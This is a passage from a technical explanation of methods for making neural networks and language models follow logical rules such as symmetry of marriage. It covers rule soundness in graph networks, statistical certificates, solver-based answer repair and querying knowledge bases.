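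With relations, there is often more than one way to restore consistency. If a classifier accepts Ada as Ben's spouse but not Ben as Ada's, the system can discard the description of either Ada or Ben. It can accept only the answers that hold whichever description it discards, or discard both to be safe. Papi reports that deciding whether any useful consistent interpretation exists is NP-complete. Answering questions is harder still, especially under the policy that compares every way of discarding descriptions. Early tests succeeded on data of moderate size, and a specialised network verifier was much faster than a general solver.

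### Which rules a graph network follows

We can ask directly whether a graph neural network satisfies a Datalog rule. Such a network takes a set of triples as input and predicts further triples. It gives each entity a list of numbers, and each layer updates that list by adding up the lists of the entity's neighbours, with different weights for each relation. A rule is sound for the network if, for every possible set of input triples, the network predicts every triple that applying the rule once would derive.

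Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, tested R-GCN, one of the most common networks of this kind. They took facts from WordNet and from FB15k-237, chose rules of a given form, such as symmetry, and added the rules' consequences to the data. They then trained two-layer networks with ten random seeds and checked which of the chosen rules were sound:

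| Data with added symmetry | Network | Accuracy | Chosen rules that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | Standard R-GCN | 98.95% | 0% |
| WordNet | No negative weights | 100% | 100% |
| FB15k-237 | Standard R-GCN | 94.03% | 0% |
| FB15k-237 | No negative weights | 98.11% | 91.4% |

No Datalog rule was sound for any standard R-GCN that Morris and colleagues trained, because the networks had negative weights. Suppose a network gives (Ben, spouse, Ada) a score of 3 if the data contain (Ada, spouse, Ben), subtracts 0.1 for each of Ben's colleagues, and predicts the fact if the result is at least 1. Given (Ada, spouse, Ben), it predicts (Ben, spouse, Ada) if Ben has 20 colleagues but not if he has 21. They proved that, for every output of the standard networks, adding enough facts of the right kind can always push a prediction below the threshold.

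Setting negative weights to zero after every training step prevents extra facts from lowering a score. One can then check a rule on a few tiny data sets. To test symmetry, one gives the network only (a, spouse, b) and sees whether it predicts (b, spouse, a), then repeats the test with the same entity in both places. If both tests succeed, the rule holds for any larger data set, because the network ignores entity names and extra facts cannot lower the score.

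The restriction also limits what a network can learn. Without negative weights, it can't learn the rule that someone with no spouse is single, because that conclusion has to be withdrawn when a marriage is added. On WordNet data with a mixture of ordinary rules and rules containing "not", accuracy fell from 89% to 67%.

Soundness requires a rule to hold on every conceivable data set, including one in which Ben has a million colleagues, so an R-GCN network that fails this test for symmetry could still follow the rule on all realistic ones. Still, nobody could have told from the 98.95% accuracy that the rule could fail. Morris and colleagues list a less strict definition of soundness as future work.

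*Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) extends the method to graph networks that use a scoring function for their predictions. With DistMult and no negative weights, 88% of the added symmetry rules were sound. DistMult gives both directions of a relation the same score, so the network predicts either both or neither. The other rules were not sound because the network can predict neither direction even when the input contains one of them.

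A sound rule can also be false. On one data set, one type of network accepted almost everything, so 970 of the 980 possible single-condition rules were sound for it. Only 52% of its positive predictions were right. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (2025) even found sound rules with no conditions, which the paper calls clearly absurd. Finding such rules is useful because it exposes faults in the network.

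Many methods extract rules without proving that the network always follows them. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) finds a minimal set of features that is enough to preserve each prediction, then trains decision trees on these sets and reads rules from the trees. The rules agree closely with the network on benchmark data but could disagree with it on other data. *Symbols and Neurons*, a review of 273 studies by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, recommends building knowledge into a network during training if a property has to hold by construction, and extracting rules if explanations are needed without retraining.

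### Certificates from random questions

For a language model, the best available guarantee about a large set of questions is usually statistical. Chaudhary and colleagues developed Lumos, a programming language for stating such guarantees. The user describes a distribution of questions, often as random paths through a knowledge graph (a set of triples viewed as a network of linked entities). The program draws questions independently from this distribution, counts the acceptable answers, and computes a confidence interval for the probability that an answer is acceptable.

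The usual method is the Clopper–Pearson interval. For 95% confidence, its two ends solve

P(k or more successes, given p_low) = 0.025
P(k or fewer successes, given p_high) = 0.025

The interval therefore runs from the lowest success probability that could plausibly produce a result this good to the highest that could plausibly produce one this bad. If a model answers 240 of 300 questions correctly, the interval is about 75% to 84%. If it answers all 300 correctly, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1.2%. This is slightly more than the 1% derived above because the interval allows for error on both sides.

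To certify symmetry, a program could pick a random couple from the register, ask the model for each person's spouse, and count a success only if both answers are right. It should draw whole couples because the two questions about one couple are not independent. Earlier work that Chaudhary and colleagues build on certifies reading comprehension in this way, using general and medical knowledge graphs. Such a certificate covers how a model uses text it is given, so it is little evidence of whether the model can recall Ada when asked about Ben.

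The certificate covers only the distribution the user described. If that distribution gives every couple the same weight but customers mostly ask about recent marriages, the real success rate could lie outside the interval. A model with a 99% success rate could still fail on every couple whose names contain an accent, if such couples are rare. If another language model marks the answers, its mistakes affect the count.

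Statistical certificates are often most useful for showing that a system is unsafe. For instance, Chaudhary and colleagues found that Qwen-VL gave safe driving advice at most 10% of the time when turning right in the rain. A user can decide against using the model based on that bound, without knowing about every case.

### Repairing answers with a solver

When a model's answers contradict each other, a separate program can change some of them. BeliefBank, which Nora Kassner and colleagues introduced in 2021, stores a language model's yes-or-no answers and its confidence in each. A solver then looks for answers that satisfy a list of constraints and go against the model's confidence as little as possible.

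Suppose a model accepts "Ada's spouse is Ben" with a weight of 0.9 and rejects "Ben's spouse is Ada" with a weight of 0.7. The solver compares the costs of the possible repairs:

| Final answers | What the solver overrides | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | The model's second answer | 0.7 |
| Both false | The model's first answer | 0.9 |
| First true, second false | The symmetry constraint | The constraint's weight |

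If the constraint has a weight of 2, the solver accepts both statements. If the weight is 0.5, the solution with the lowest total penalty leaves the contradiction in place. The constraints in BeliefBank have finite weights, so the system makes answers more consistent but doesn't guarantee consistency. To get a guarantee, an engineer has to make the symmetry constraint absolute. Even then, the solver can spread an error. If Ada isn't married to Ben, the model had one wrong answer before the repair and has two afterward.

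Later systems differ mainly in where the constraints come from. ConCoRD, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues published in 2022, generates several candidate answers to each question and uses a second network to classify which of them contradict or support each other. This avoids writing rules by hand, but the solver relies on that network's predictions. In REFLEX, from 2023, Kassner and colleagues had the language model itself produce the supporting statements and the rules that connect them. REFLEX raised consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points without lowering accuracy. Because the model also supplies the rules, an error it makes about a relation can become a constraint.

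Diego Calanzone and colleagues instead trained a language model with a penalty for violating given facts and rules. The finished model needs no solver, but the penalty, like others used in training, doesn't guarantee that the rules hold in every case.

A solver's guarantee applies only to the answers it has processed together. If the program checks Ada's and Ben's marriages in one batch, the two answers agree. But if a customer later asks the model about Ben directly, the model's answer may contradict the stored one. Every question about a marriage therefore has to go through the store, and the program has to identify "Who did Ben marry?" as one.

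There are simpler ways to enforce a rule. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) mentions removing predicted links that violate a constraint, such as a limit on the number of links. Deletion can also enforce symmetry by removing every marriage predicted in only one direction, but this discards correct predictions along with false ones. In control systems such as robots, a "shield" checks each action that a network proposes and replaces it if it is unsafe, or restricts the choice to safe actions beforehand. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes both designs. It also distinguishes verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks whether it does what people need. A program that answers "nobody" to every question about a spouse would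 pass verification for symmetry but fail validation.

### Taking the answer from a knowledge base

An engineer can also avoid relying on the model's stored facts. When a customer asks who Ben is married to, the language model writes a query, a reasoner answers it from the register, and the model turns the result into a sentence. Symmetry then holds exactly in the reasoner, but this doesn't guarantee that the sentence the customer sees is correct.

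| Step | What can be guaranteed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a query | The query is well formed | It asks about another Ben or the wrong relation, or the model answers without a query |
| The reasoner answers it | The result contains everyone whom the register entails to be Ben's spouse, and nobody else | An entry or axiom is false |
| The model writes the sentence | The name is correct, if a program inserts it into a fixed template | In free text, the model may change or ignore the result |

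In the first step, software guarantees that the query is grammatical by blocking any token that would break the query language's grammar, but the query can still refer to a different Ben from the one the customer meant. Chiatti and colleagues note that the reliability of such systems depends on which tool the model selects and how it combines the results, and that both the selection and the combination are often brittle. According to Renkhoff and colleagues, existing methods partly suffice for checking the symbolic and neural components separately, but some combined designs need new methods.

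An engineer can still give a figure for the whole system by combining a proof with statistics. Suppose tests show, each with 97.5% confidence, that at most 2% of queries are wrong and at most 1% of answers are wrongly worded. If the reasoner is sound and complete, then with 95% confidence at least 97% of the answers customers receive match what the register entails. This holds even if the two kinds of error are related, as long as the tests used the kinds of question that customers ask. To rule out the remaining errors, the engineer would have to replace the free-text question with a form in which the customer selects Ben's entry, and the model's sentence with a fixed template. The guarantee would then cover every answer, but the language model would no longer play any part in producing them.
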